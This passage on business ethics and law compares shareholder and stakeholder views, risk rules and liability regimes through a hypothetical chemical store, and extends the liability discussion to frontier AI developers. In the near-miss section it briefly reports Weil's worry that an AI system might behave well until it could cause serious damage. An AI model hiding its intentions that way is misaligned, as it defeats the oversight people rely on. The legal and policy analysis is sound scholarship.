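Friedman's defenders could reply that poisoning people's drinking water violates ethical custom, so he doesn't belong among the minimalists. That seems fair to Friedman, but they would be conceding most of what Mejia wants.

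Mejia rejects the idea that managers' obligations rest on an inherited duty not to harm anyone, an idea the business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh has developed in detail. Such a duty would forbid a firm from putting a competitor out of business by selling better products at lower prices, which firms may do, and it would overlook wrongs that harm no one, such as some broken promises. Mejia also thinks that firms may have strict duties to rescue strangers, and mentions Merck's donation of Mectizan, a drug for river blindness. If another company's tank leaked and only the gas firm had breathing equipment nearby, the firm might have to lend it, even though it had done nothing to cause the danger.

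Risk is harder to fit into this account. Mejia says that once a manager has identified a nonelective duty, it is clear how to fulfil it. That is true of the duty not to murder, but decent shareholders could disagree about whether the safer design is worth its cost. Mejia could reply that managers must always take reasonable care, even if it takes judgement to decide what is reasonable. This is probably right, but then most of the difficulty about the gas store is in deciding what care is reasonable. His argument does show that the shareholders cannot escape the duty, whatever it requires, by leaving the decision to a manager.

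### Profits that markets are not meant to reward

The philosopher Joseph Heath begins with the reasons for letting firms seek profit. Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, report that he compares business to war, because both involve conduct that would normally be antisocial. Good neighbours don't try to take away each other's livelihoods, but a baker may try to win every customer in the street. We need to know what justifies this permission and where it stops.

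Heath's answer is efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Economists have proved that self-interested buyers and sellers will reach such an outcome in a perfectly competitive market. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue 2022) explains that the proof needs very demanding conditions. For example, everyone must have full information, nobody may have the power to set prices, and no costs, such as those of pollution, may fall on outsiders. When a condition doesn't hold, the market can fail, and a firm may profit without making anything worth more than it costs.

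Heath concludes that managers may not exploit market failures. Rauterberg (2016), in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, describes Heath's ideal manager as a custodian of social efficiency. In his 2023 book, which Mejia and Mass review, Heath argues that firms must hold back when they have market power, avoid creating or exploiting gaps in other people's information, and avoid making it more costly for people to contract with each other. Firms must also avoid producing negative externalities, or at least minimise them.

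The gas store is cheap partly because the town bears a danger that the firm doesn't pay for. The saving isn't the kind of profit that justifies letting firms compete, so the law's permission alone doesn't entitle the firm to pursue it. Lawmakers are supposed to correct market failures, but Heath expects managers not to profit from the ones that remain.

Heath's approach also permits the rival firm's losses. The rival loses money through a change in prices, which economists call a pecuniary externality, and such losses are part of how competition works. The danger to the townspeople and the villagers does not reach them through prices, so this reason does not apply to it. The danger to the villagers counts just as much, even though they live across a border.

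Endörfer and Larue think Heath doesn't take seriously enough the losses people suffer when prices change. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Red apples go out of fashion, and Ann, who has no savings, loses her income and starves, while Bob does well. The outcome is efficient both before and after the change, so a gain in efficiency can't justify her death. Heath holds that the benefits of competition as a whole outweigh such harms, and that governments could prevent the worst of them by redistributing wealth. Endörfer and Larue answer that redistribution creates losers, which weakens his claim that markets benefit everyone.

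They suggest adding a constraint that nobody may exploit a market failure that will foreseeably cause significant harm. This fits the townspeople well if exposing them to danger counts as harm. As worded, it wouldn't help Ann, because no market failure caused her loss.

There is a further difficulty with basing the town's protection on efficiency. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath does not derive his rules from rights or fairness. Suppose each of the 20,000 townspeople paid the firm $55 a year to build the safer design. The firm would collect $1.1 million, spend $1 million and keep the rest. If every resident preferred paying to living with the danger, everyone would be better off than under the cheaper design. But it would look a lot like extortion. Making the firm pay, by contrast, leaves its shareholders worse off, so it isn't a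 gain for everyone. (Few reforms are. Even a law against fraud, as Rauterberg points out, makes con artists worse off.)

Heath can still explain why the firm should pay. If the price of the chemical doesn't reflect the danger, customers will buy too much of it, and 20,000 people can't easily negotiate with a firm over a danger that many of them don't know about. Both points are sound, but a townswoman who learned what was in the tanks would complain that the firm was risking her life to save money, not that the chemical was too cheap. Her complaint is much closer to what Goodpaster and Mejia say.

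### Doing without stakeholders

Heath sees no need to organise business ethics around stakeholders. If the townspeople bear an externality, the firm has to do something about it, whether or not anyone counts them as stakeholders. A manager also can't work out from a list of stakeholder groups what she owes to each of them.

Heath's other worry is accountability. Mejia includes him among the writers who argue that other models of governance make managers harder to hold to account. Shareholders can at least roughly judge a manager who has one aim. If she answers to five groups, she can defend almost any decision by naming a group that gained from it. She could, for example, defend an extravagant new head office as a benefit for the staff. Heath also thinks it helps that investors want much the same thing, because this gives managers fewer chances to "play divide and conquer against them", as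 Mejia and Mass put it.

Freeman and his followers don't have to accept that picture of their view. They can agree with Goodpaster that managers owe different things to different groups, and add that a manager with a single aim can also mislead people about how well she is doing. They can also question the effect of teaching managers to think of profit as the aim and ethics as a set of limits. Harris and Freeman (2008) warn against treating business decisions as if they had no moral consequences. They argue that when theorists describe profit as the firm's single objective and managers act accordingly, ethical considerations remain, but people come to value them less. A manager at the gas firm might start to treat the town's safety as an obstacle and look for a consultant who will tell her that the risk is too small to matter.

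Mejia replies that this criticism attacks a straw man because, under the encompassing version, managers must look for moral limits in every business decision. He is right about the theory, but he also says that people in business have tended to focus on maximising profits and have missed the limits, which is more or less what worries Harris and Freeman.

Heath's rules are also hard to use. Mejia and Mass say that recognising a morally objectionable market failure takes training in economics, political theory and moral philosophy, which very few managers have. A plant manager will find it easier to ask who lives downwind and what the gas would do to them. Stakeholder theorists can fairly claim this as an advantage, though the manager would still have to decide how much to spend on protecting those people.

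### Decisions on which the label makes a difference

Probably none of these writers would let the gas firm keep a valve that its engineers expect to fail this year with people asleep downwind. Because they agree about cases like this, the stakeholder label can seem to make no practical difference. Boise State's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory* comes close to this view. Friedman already requires firms to respect ethical custom, so if ethics requires managers to consider everyone they affect, his disagreement with stakeholder theorists mostly disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the philosopher Wayne Norman's suggestion that "stakeholder" may now be best understood as a mindset, in which case the two models might not conflict at all.

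We can test the claim by comparing what managers should do in three decisions. The shareholder model here includes moral limits like Mejia's.

| Decision | Shareholder model | Stakeholder model, town not on the list | Stakeholder model, town on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a valve that will probably fail this year | Required | Required | Required |
| Spend $1 million a year to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release | Required if a constraint covers the risk, otherwise only if it pays | Required if a constraint covers the risk, otherwise only if it helps people on the list | Required if a constraint covers the risk, otherwise managers weigh the town's safety against the cost |
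| Spend $50,000 a year to pipe waste heat to the town's swimming pool | Only if it pays | Only if it helps people on the list | Managers weigh the town's benefit against the cost |

The claim holds for the valve but not for the pool. The townspeople lose nothing they already have if the firm lets its waste heat escape, so no constraint requires the firm to help them. On the shareholder model, the firm should keep the $50,000 for its shareholders, who can give to the pool themselves if they like. If the townspeople count as stakeholders, their enjoyment of a warmer pool is a reason to spend the money, though perhaps not a strong one.

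The safer design matters much more, but whether the townspeople count as stakeholders affects that decision only if the constraint doesn't settle it. If endangering 20,000 people to save $1 million a year is simply wrong, the firm must build the safer design on either model. But suppose the managers conclude, rightly or wrongly, that a chance of 1 in 10,000 is too small for any constraint to apply. On the shareholder model, they then have no further reason to consider the townspeople, except as possible claimants or protesters. If the townspeople are stakeholders, the managers must still weigh the danger to them against the saving.

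The views also differ over who decides how safe the store should be. Friedman would mostly leave it to legislators. Mejia would have managers imagine what moral shareholders would want, and Heath would have them reason more like a regulator who wants the market to work well. Stakeholder theorists usually have managers balance the groups' interests, though Phillips would have the groups themselves discuss the norms. The villagers may do worst under Friedman's arrangement, but they don't get to decide for themselves under any of the others either.

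The label "stakeholder" could also change what managers notice. Goodpaster remarks that identifying the people a decision affects takes imagination, which can lead managers to care about them but doesn't have to. Harris and Freeman's warning about profit-centred theories gives this idea some support, but it doesn't show that calling neighbours stakeholders would make a gas store any safer.

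## Weighing a small chance of great harm against the firm's gains

To decide whether the safer design is worth $1 million a year, the gas firm's board needs to put a dollar value on the deaths the design would prevent. Suppose it values a life at $10 million. Roughly, this means that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, so together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. It doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum.

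A release that killed 2,000 people would then cost $20 billion. The chance of a release is 1 in 10,000 each year, so the expected loss is $2 million a year. This is an average over a very long time, and in almost every year the loss would be zero. The safer design removes this expected loss for $1 million, so it is worth buying for society as a whole.

The shareholders' sums come out the other way. With limited liability, they can lose no more than the firm's $400 million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $400 million costs the firm $40,000 a year on average, so the safer design would cost shareholders 25 times as much as it saved them. In general:

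*Firm's expected cost = chance of the accident × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets*

Society's expected cost is the same chance multiplied by the whole harm. When the harm exceeds the firm's assets, other people bear the difference, which here is $1.96 million of the $2 million.

At $10 million a life, forty deaths would use up all the firm's money. If sirens and an evacuation plan reduced a release's death toll from 2,000 to 200, the town's expected losses would fall by $1.8 million a year. Shareholders would save nothing, because 200 deaths would still cost $2 billion and bankrupt the firm. Halving the chance of a release would save them $20,000 a year. So the firm has a weak financial reason to make a release less likely and none to make it less deadly. It could also cut its expected cost to $2,000 a year, without improving safety, by moving the store into a subsidiary with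 assets of $20 million.

Real boards probably care more than this. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the usual model of a firm that can't pay its victims leaves out future profits and everything people value besides money. The gas firm's directors may live in the town, and they presumably don't want to kill anyone, but a town shouldn't have to rely on that.

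### Four rules for the same decision

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Under this test, now called the Hand formula, it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss. The gas firm would be negligent if it chose the cheaper design, since the precaution costs $1 million and the expected loss is $2 million. The formula counts the whole loss, not just the part the firm could pay, so a board that applied it honestly would reach the right answer for society.

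That answer depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The safer design prevents one death every five years on average, so it costs $5 million per death prevented. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used a much lower value. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, gives £1.65 million for 2008, about $3 million at that year's exchange rate. With that figure, the expected loss is only $600,000 a year, and the firm could keep the cheaper design under the Hand formula.

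British operators face a stricter test, because they must adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. HSE mentions a suggested upper ratio of 10 to 1, with higher ratios applying to more serious risks. Even at the lower value of a life, the safer design would cost less than twice its benefit, so the gas firm would probably still have to build it.

Courts also apply negligence law more narrowly than the formula suggests. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that after a car crash a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. The townspeople's lawyers might therefore do better by challenging a missed inspection than by challenging the decision to keep so much gas beside a town.

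A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't account for how the danger is spread. Twenty people who each face a 1 in 100 chance of death every year have the same expected loss as 20,000 people who each face a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the safer design cost $3 million a year, the firm could still leave either group in danger under the formula, though most of us would think it had treated the twenty appallingly.

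A limit on each person's risk would protect the people most exposed. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year. The average townsperson's risk is exactly at the limit, but someone who lives beside the tanks and would die in any release faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit.

HSE began publishing limits of this kind after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended it in 1986. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, above which a risk is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. It treats risks below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, people can be expected to tolerate a risk only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The average townsperson's risk is in this middle band, so the firm would have to do more than show that the risk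 was under the upper limit.

HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises against significant developments where the risk is above 1 in 100,000 a year, because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering what is already there. This makes economic sense, but it gives people who might move to the area more protection than people who already live there.

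A limit on each person's risk also ignores how many people are exposed. A store that exposed two million people to the same individual risk would pass the same test. HSE therefore has a separate limit for accidents that would kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The chance of a release from the gas store is half that, but a release would kill 2,000 people. The withdrawn guidance assumes that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, which gives a limit of 1 in 200,000 a year for 2,000 deaths. On that assumption, the chance of a release is 20 times too high. However, the guidance also says that inspectors did not at the time enforce improvements on these grounds alone.

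HSE based the figure of 50 deaths on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged that risk to be just tolerable after improvements, so the figure reflects what a government accepted on behalf of one community. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. A firm could still misuse a limit by treating it as a target. And if ten firms each exposed the town to a risk of 1 in 100,000, every firm would be within the limit, but the residents would face a combined risk of 1 in 10,000.

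Neither the Hand formula nor a risk limit determines who should get the $1 million a year that the cheaper design saves. Under a fairness rule like Hansson's, the people who bear the risk must share in the gain. Each resident has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $10 million loss, which is an expected loss of $100 a year. If the firm split its entire saving equally among the residents, each would get $50 a year, so no division of the money could make the cheaper design a good deal for all of them.

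Now suppose the safer design cost $3 million a year. The firm could keep the cheaper one, pay every resident $100 a year and still have $1 million left. Under the Hand formula, the firm could keep all $3 million. The fairness rule, which would not allow this, seems better on this point, but it can mislead the board too. A poor town might accept a small payment for a terrible danger, and a resident killed in the third year would have received $300. Payments to the town would also not help the village across the border.

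Under a precautionary rule, the board should guard against serious and irreversible harm even if it can't say how likely the harm is. Nobody can undo 2,000 deaths, so the board should choose the safer design without waiting for a better estimate. The rule is attractive partly because estimates of rare accidents are often poor. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but think there is a 10% chance that they have missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 900, and the expected loss is nearly $22 million a year, almost all of it from the possibility that the engineers are wrong.

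The precautionary rule gives no guidance on when to stop spending, and it fails when every option could end badly. If the gas is chlorine and the region uses it to disinfect drinking water, closing the store might cause an epidemic. HSE makes a related complaint that some rules based on equal protection for everyone can, in practice, push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and very costly precautions.

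| Rule | If the safer design costs $1 million a year | If it costs $3 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Build it | Keep the cheaper design |
| Nobody above 1 in 100,000 a year | Build it, or find another way to protect the people nearest the tanks | The same |
| Those at risk must share the gain | Build it, because the saving is too small to make up for the danger | Keep the cheaper design only if residents get a fair share of the saving |
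| Precaution against irreversible harm | Build it | Build it |

The rules agree on the gas store at $1 million but not at $3 million, so the board needs to settle which rule is best only in the second case. HSE's approach, which applies a limit first and then weighs costs with a bias towards safety, seems the most sensible of the available compromises. Its upper limit is a constraint, so it gives people who aren't stakeholders some protection against risk as well as harm, although someone still has to choose the limit. The firm should also have to show the residents what they get in return.

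### When nobody can pay afterwards

A shareholder might object that the firm needn't do any of this, because it can compensate people if something goes wrong. Compensation works tolerably well for car crashes because most victims survive to receive the money, an insurer's customers don't all crash on the same day, and one claim is small compared with the premiums other drivers have paid.

After a gas release, the people with the strongest claims would be dead. Their families could claim, but they would all claim at once, and the firm's $400 million would cover 2 cents of each dollar lost. Insurance might not cover the rest. Trout finds that the largest single policies for property damage and liability are in the low billions of dollars, and that a company holding several might have $20 billion in coverage at most, all of which would be used up by the gas release.

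Frontier AI developers have a similar problem with losses that arrive together. Thousands of businesses may rely on one company's model, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but could not price a failure that set off thousands of claims at once.

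Many insurers are trying to avoid such claims. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in insurers' general liability filings across 49 American states by mid-2026. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

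### Liability without proof of fault

If compensation will come too late, the law could at least change how the firm weighs risk against profit before anyone dies. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil argues that they should treat frontier AI development the same way, because nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe. Even a developer that follows every best practice could release a dangerous system.

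*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill along these lines for American states, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable if an AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage within a year or badly disrupted critical infrastructure. They could not argue in their defense that the model acted autonomously, or use contracts to shift liability to their customers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

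The model bill partly addresses limited liability. If several developers helped create a harmful model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them. A parent company that managed the work day to day would be liable along with its subsidiary, so putting the gas store into a company with $20 million would not shield the parent. Passive investors would keep their protection, though, and the bill doesn't require insurance.

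For the gas store, strict liability alone would change very little. If victims could prove negligence only half the time, the firm's expected cost would be $20,000 a year. Strict liability would raise it to $40,000, still far below $1 million. The rule has much more effect when the company is rich. Trout thinks it very unlikely that a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, so strict liability could make them count the full cost of a disaster of that size. Using mid-2025 figures, he thought the same judgment could bankrupt many of the start-ups, though OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise more money from investors. Those two companies' finances have changed a great deal since then.

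The usual objection to strict liability is that it would hold back useful technology. Weil answers that it would do so only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when developers ought to slow down. This is mostly right, but developers don't collect all the benefits of their work, so a company that had to pay for every harm might abandon a project that was good for society. Weil also accepts that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for injuries elsewhere, but victims might struggle to collect from a company with no assets in their country.

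American lawmakers have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. VentureBeat reported that a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

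### Making the firm buy insurance

A law could also require the gas firm to insure itself for the full $20 billion. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be about $2 million a year with the cheaper design and almost nothing with the safer one. The firm would then save money by spending $1 million on safety. This works only if the insurer can tell the designs apart. If it charged every chemical firm of the same size $2 million, the gas firm would pay the premium and keep the cheaper design.

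Something like this happened with cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers mostly assessed customers with questionnaires and set premiums by revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower a customer's premium. Insurers had little data because companies kept most attacks quiet. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led them to double or triple many premiums. They also brought in lawyers early after an attack, which helped to limit the customer's liability but didn't make the next attack less likely. Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. They would rather start by requiring companies to report incidents, so that somebody collects the data.

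Trout is more hopeful about insurance for catastrophes. He works for an insurer of AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. He agrees that a broad requirement to buy insurance would work badly, and proposes a narrow one that covers only catastrophic accidents at a few large developers. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Cyber insurers feared that thorough inspections would drive customers to a competitor. A sole insurer wouldn't have that worry, though developers might resist strict inspections by an insurer they jointly own.

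Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem with developers' incentives. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The race for customers and the founders' overconfidence seem to him at least as important. If he is right, the gap between $40,000 and $2 million explains the gas firm's behavior better than that of some AI companies. An insurer that could demand safety measures might still help, but merely having enough money to compensate victims would not.

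An insurance mandate has to rest on liability because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, premiums will not reflect the harm companies do if they don't expect to pay for it. The cover also has to be available. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy for AI errors with a limit of $50 million, so a law that required $20 billion tomorrow might amount to a ban. Insurers may refuse cover because they lack data, and a refusal for that reason is little evidence of how dangerous the activity is, though some people would still welcome a ban on risks that nobody will insure.

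Developers could pool their resources instead. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, which would give each a reason to watch the others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines this idea with an industry mutual and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs. In the chemical industry, ten firms like the gas firm could together pay $4 billion, a fifth of the cost of a release. The victims would be better off, but nine of the firms might have done nothing wrong. Competitors are also usually reluctant to show each other how their plants work.

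Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes nuclear power as a successful model. Nuclear operators are strictly liable up to a cap and must buy insurance. Weil thinks the cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters, since an operator has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond it. The gas firm's $400 million has the same effect, even though it isn't a legal cap.

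For losses beyond private insurance, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. The premiums matter because a free promise to pay would reassure the town's residents about compensation without changing the firm's calculation. A premium of $2 million a year, which the firm could avoid by building the safer design, would change its decision even if the government never had to pay a claim.

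### Damages for near misses

Weil's more unusual proposal concerns accidents that do limited harm but show that something much worse could have happened. The company would pay the victims ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. It would pay while it still had money and the courts were still open.

Suppose the gas store has small leaks, each of which injures a few people and reveals the danger of a major release. To make the firm bear the full $2 million a year, courts would have to set the damages for each leak at $20 billion divided by the number of leaks expected for each major release. With 100 leaks per release, each would cost the firm $200 million, which it could pay. With ten, each would cost $2 billion, five times what the firm has. The scheme can impose the whole cost only with at least 50 leaks per release, because the harm is 50 times the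 firm's assets. Weil makes the same point about AI. A thousand warnings for every catastrophe would let courts deal with harms up to a thousand times the insurable maximum, but ten would probably be too few.

Nobody knows the ratio for AI. Weil thinks a system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage, in which case there might be no small accidents to punish.

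A case from July 2026 shows how hard it could be for a court to set punitive damages under Weil's scheme. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) discusses OpenAI's responsibility for a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The known damage was slight, and the stolen data included the answers to a test of hacking ability. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. A jury could put a price on the stolen answers fairly easily, but to set punitive damages it would also have to decide what catastrophe the breach had nearly become and how likely that had been.

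*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that such guesses would give companies a very unclear signal about what to fix. The damages would also be a new use of an old remedy and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be valid. If a small leak did $1 million of harm, an award of $200 million would far exceed that ratio. A firm that faced $200 million in damages for every leak would also have a strong reason to hide leaks. Airlines learn a lot from near misses partly because pilots can report many of them without fear of punishment.

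If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before developers release their systems, as the United States does for new drugs. Similarly, the permit authority could refuse the gas store's cheaper design. Refusal would cost the firm $1 million a year and would not depend on how much money the firm had left after a disaster.

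## What the law lets or makes directors consider

Suppose the permit authority would allow either design for the gas store. One of the firm's directors thinks it is wrong to endanger 20,000 people to save $1 million a year, and she wants to vote for the safer design. The money belongs to the company, so she needs to know whether she may spend it to protect people who don't own shares. She might also ask whether the law requires her to consider them.

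What the law allows or requires directors to consider depends on where the company is registered. Many large American companies register in Delaware, whose courts specialise in company law. Directors of Delaware companies owe their fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. In 2022 a shareholder tried to use that rule to protect outsiders.

### A shareholder with a stake in everything else

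In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Meta shareholder James McRitchie sued the company's directors, including its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, for running the company in a way that harmed the rest of the economy.

McRitchie's argument began with the word "stockholders". Stockholders are investors, and sensible investors spread their money over many companies, so their returns depend mainly on the whole market, which over time follows the economy. He concluded that directors who serve their stockholders must do what is best for the economy as a whole.

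Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every company, and Meta makes an extra $1 billion in a way that costs other companies $3 billion. The fund gains $10 million on its Meta shares and loses $30 million on the others. On McRitchie's theory, Meta's directors have failed the fund even though Meta's share price has gone up.

The complaint relied on press reports about leaked company documents. Meta's researchers had found that heavier Instagram use made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. According to internal memos, a change to Facebook's algorithm had increased users' activity while making the site "an angrier place". Meta's board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but the company had spent $44 billion buying back its shares in 2021. McRitchie complained that Meta's risk managers considered community safety and human rights only when these posed a risk to Meta.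 The court had to assume all this was true, because the directors had asked it to dismiss the case before trial.

McRitchie also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg held Meta shares worth about $67.6 billion, so he gained when Meta did well at other companies' expense. If that counted as a conflict, the directors would have to prove that their decisions had been entirely fair to diversified shareholders. McRitchie suggested starting with companies large enough to affect the whole economy, in case the court thought this too drastic for every company.

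The directors did not deny running Meta for the benefit of its shareholders as owners of Meta shares. They argued that Delaware law required them to do so.

### Why the court dismissed the case

The judge, Travis Laster, agreed with them that directors owe duties to their company's shareholders as investors in that company. Laster knew of no Delaware decision that had stated this explicitly, which he put down to courts taking it for granted. But Delaware's Supreme Court had relied on the idea for decades, and a lower court could not overturn it.

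Directors have to seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders, but they may consider other people's interests as a means to that end. Laster thinks directors should consider how their decisions affect society, because those who turn their company into a "pariah" will not create lasting value. This is roughly what Goodpaster called a strategic synthesis. The gas firm's directors can consider the town because a frightened town is bad for business, but on this view the town's safety is not one of their aims.

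Laster took McRitchie's point about externalities more seriously than his point about the word "stockholders". He accepted that externalities are a serious concern but denied that directors' duties are the right tool for addressing them.

One reason is that what benefits diversified investors can harm society. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that someone with shares in two competing firms may do best if both produce less and charge more. An investor with shares in both the gas firm and its rival might want them to stop competing on price, at their customers' expense. McRitchie's rule could therefore have protected the rival, whose complaint is one of the weakest.

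A win for McRitchie would have done much less for the town. A release would cost other companies some workers and customers, but far less than $20 billion. The $20 billion is the value of the lives lost, and most of that loss would not lower the value of anyone's shares. If the village across the border is poor, its destruction might hardly affect a pension fund. Directors would therefore have had to consider outsiders only to the extent that harm to them reduced other companies' profits.

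Laster's other reasons are political. If voters can't agree on what to do about a social problem, shareholders may not agree either. And if Delaware tried to regulate externalities through its company law, firms that disliked the rules could register in another state.

He would rather leave the job to regulation, as Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had recommended. Company law can help by forbidding directors to break regulations for profit. Some scholars have argued that fines are prices, which a firm should pay whenever breaking the law earns more. Laster writes that this view "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". Suppose the permit required the safer design and the fine for ignoring it was $300,000 a year. The gas firm would save $700,000 by paying the fine, but its directors could not loyally do so.

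That rule is useful, but it protects the town only if the law already forbids the cheaper design, and companies have some influence over which laws get passed. Strine became more worried about this influence after he left the bench. In 2021 he wrote that economic elites were using corporate power to weaken the political process that was supposed to protect workers, consumers and the environment. He still thought Delaware directors served their own company's shareholders, but he had more sympathy with people who wanted to reform company law.

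Laster also told McRitchie that companies could already adopt the rule he wanted by writing it into their charters, the documents that set out their purposes and powers. A charter could limit a company to businesses that avoid "externalities that benefit the corporation at the expense of the economy as a whole". It could instead limit the directors' powers, or state that directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors.

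This helps people founding a company more than it helps McRitchie. Zuckerberg owned only 13.6% of Meta's equity, but his shares carried extra votes that gave him a majority, so the other shareholders could not have changed the charter without him.

### What a willing board may do

The court decided that McRitchie could not force Meta's directors to reduce externalities. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* argues that directors may still choose to do so, and that Laster's emphasis on the single firm obscures this.

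The argument rests on the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board can use this freedom to avoid an externality. If the shareholders disapprove, they can elect different directors.

According to the commentary, boards already consider what shareholders own elsewhere. Boards tend to avoid making a company safer by buying businesses in unrelated industries, because diversified shareholders have already spread their risk and don't want to pay for it twice. Courts have also let controlling shareholders pursue wider interests. In a 1971 case, Sinclair Oil had a Venezuelan subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary unable to expand. The court allowed the dividends because the other shareholders received their share. If directors can accommodate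 a controlling owner's other investments, it seems odd to forbid them to consider those of ordinary shareholders.

So the gas firm's director can vote for the safer design. She could say that it will make the permit easier to renew, help the firm recruit engineers and keep it from becoming a pariah. Those benefits might not add up to $1 million a year, but a court would be very unlikely to check.

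Her position is less certain if she writes in the minutes that the safer design will always cost shareholders money and that she supports it purely for the town's sake. According to the commentary, Delaware does not require directors to maximise profit when doing so would create externalities they want to avoid. But Laster quotes Strine as saying that directors may consider other interests "only as a means of promoting stockholder welfare". A prudent director would therefore present her moral reason as a business reason, even if she finds that a little dishonest.

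### A British duty to think about the community

Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires British directors to consider outsiders. A director must act in the way she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole", who in most companies are the shareholders. In doing so, she must "have regard" to, among other things, employees, suppliers, customers and "the impact of the company's operations on the community and the environment".

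Section 172 requires a director to act for the benefit of shareholders, but only to have regard to the community. She has to think about what a release would do to the town, but if she honestly concludes that the cheaper design is better for the company, she has met the section's requirements, although safety law may still forbid that design. The section leaves open whether "the community" includes a village in another country.

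The government's explanatory notes to the Companies Act 2006 call this "enlightened shareholder value". They say that paying lip service to the list is not enough, and that directors will often have to take action. But they also say that a director acting in good faith is not liable for a faulty process that made no difference to her decision. If the gas firm's board forgot about the town but would have chosen the cheaper design anyway, the omission would have no legal consequence under this section of the Act.

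The townspeople could not sue over it in any case. Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance* that directors owe these duties to the company, so the company has the right to bring a claim. It is unlikely to sue directors over a decision that saved it money.

Under section 172, if a company's purposes include something besides its members' benefit, directors must pursue those purposes too. The section also preserves other rules that require directors to consider creditors in some circumstances, such as when the company is close to insolvency. Those rules could benefit the gas firm's lender as the firm's finances worsened, but the townspeople would become creditors only after the gas had injured them.

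### Permission that directors seldom used

Many American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which permit directors to consider groups other than shareholders but, unlike British law, don't require them to. A director who wanted to protect the town would have little need to claim that doing so served shareholders, but the statute wouldn't make an indifferent director consider the town.

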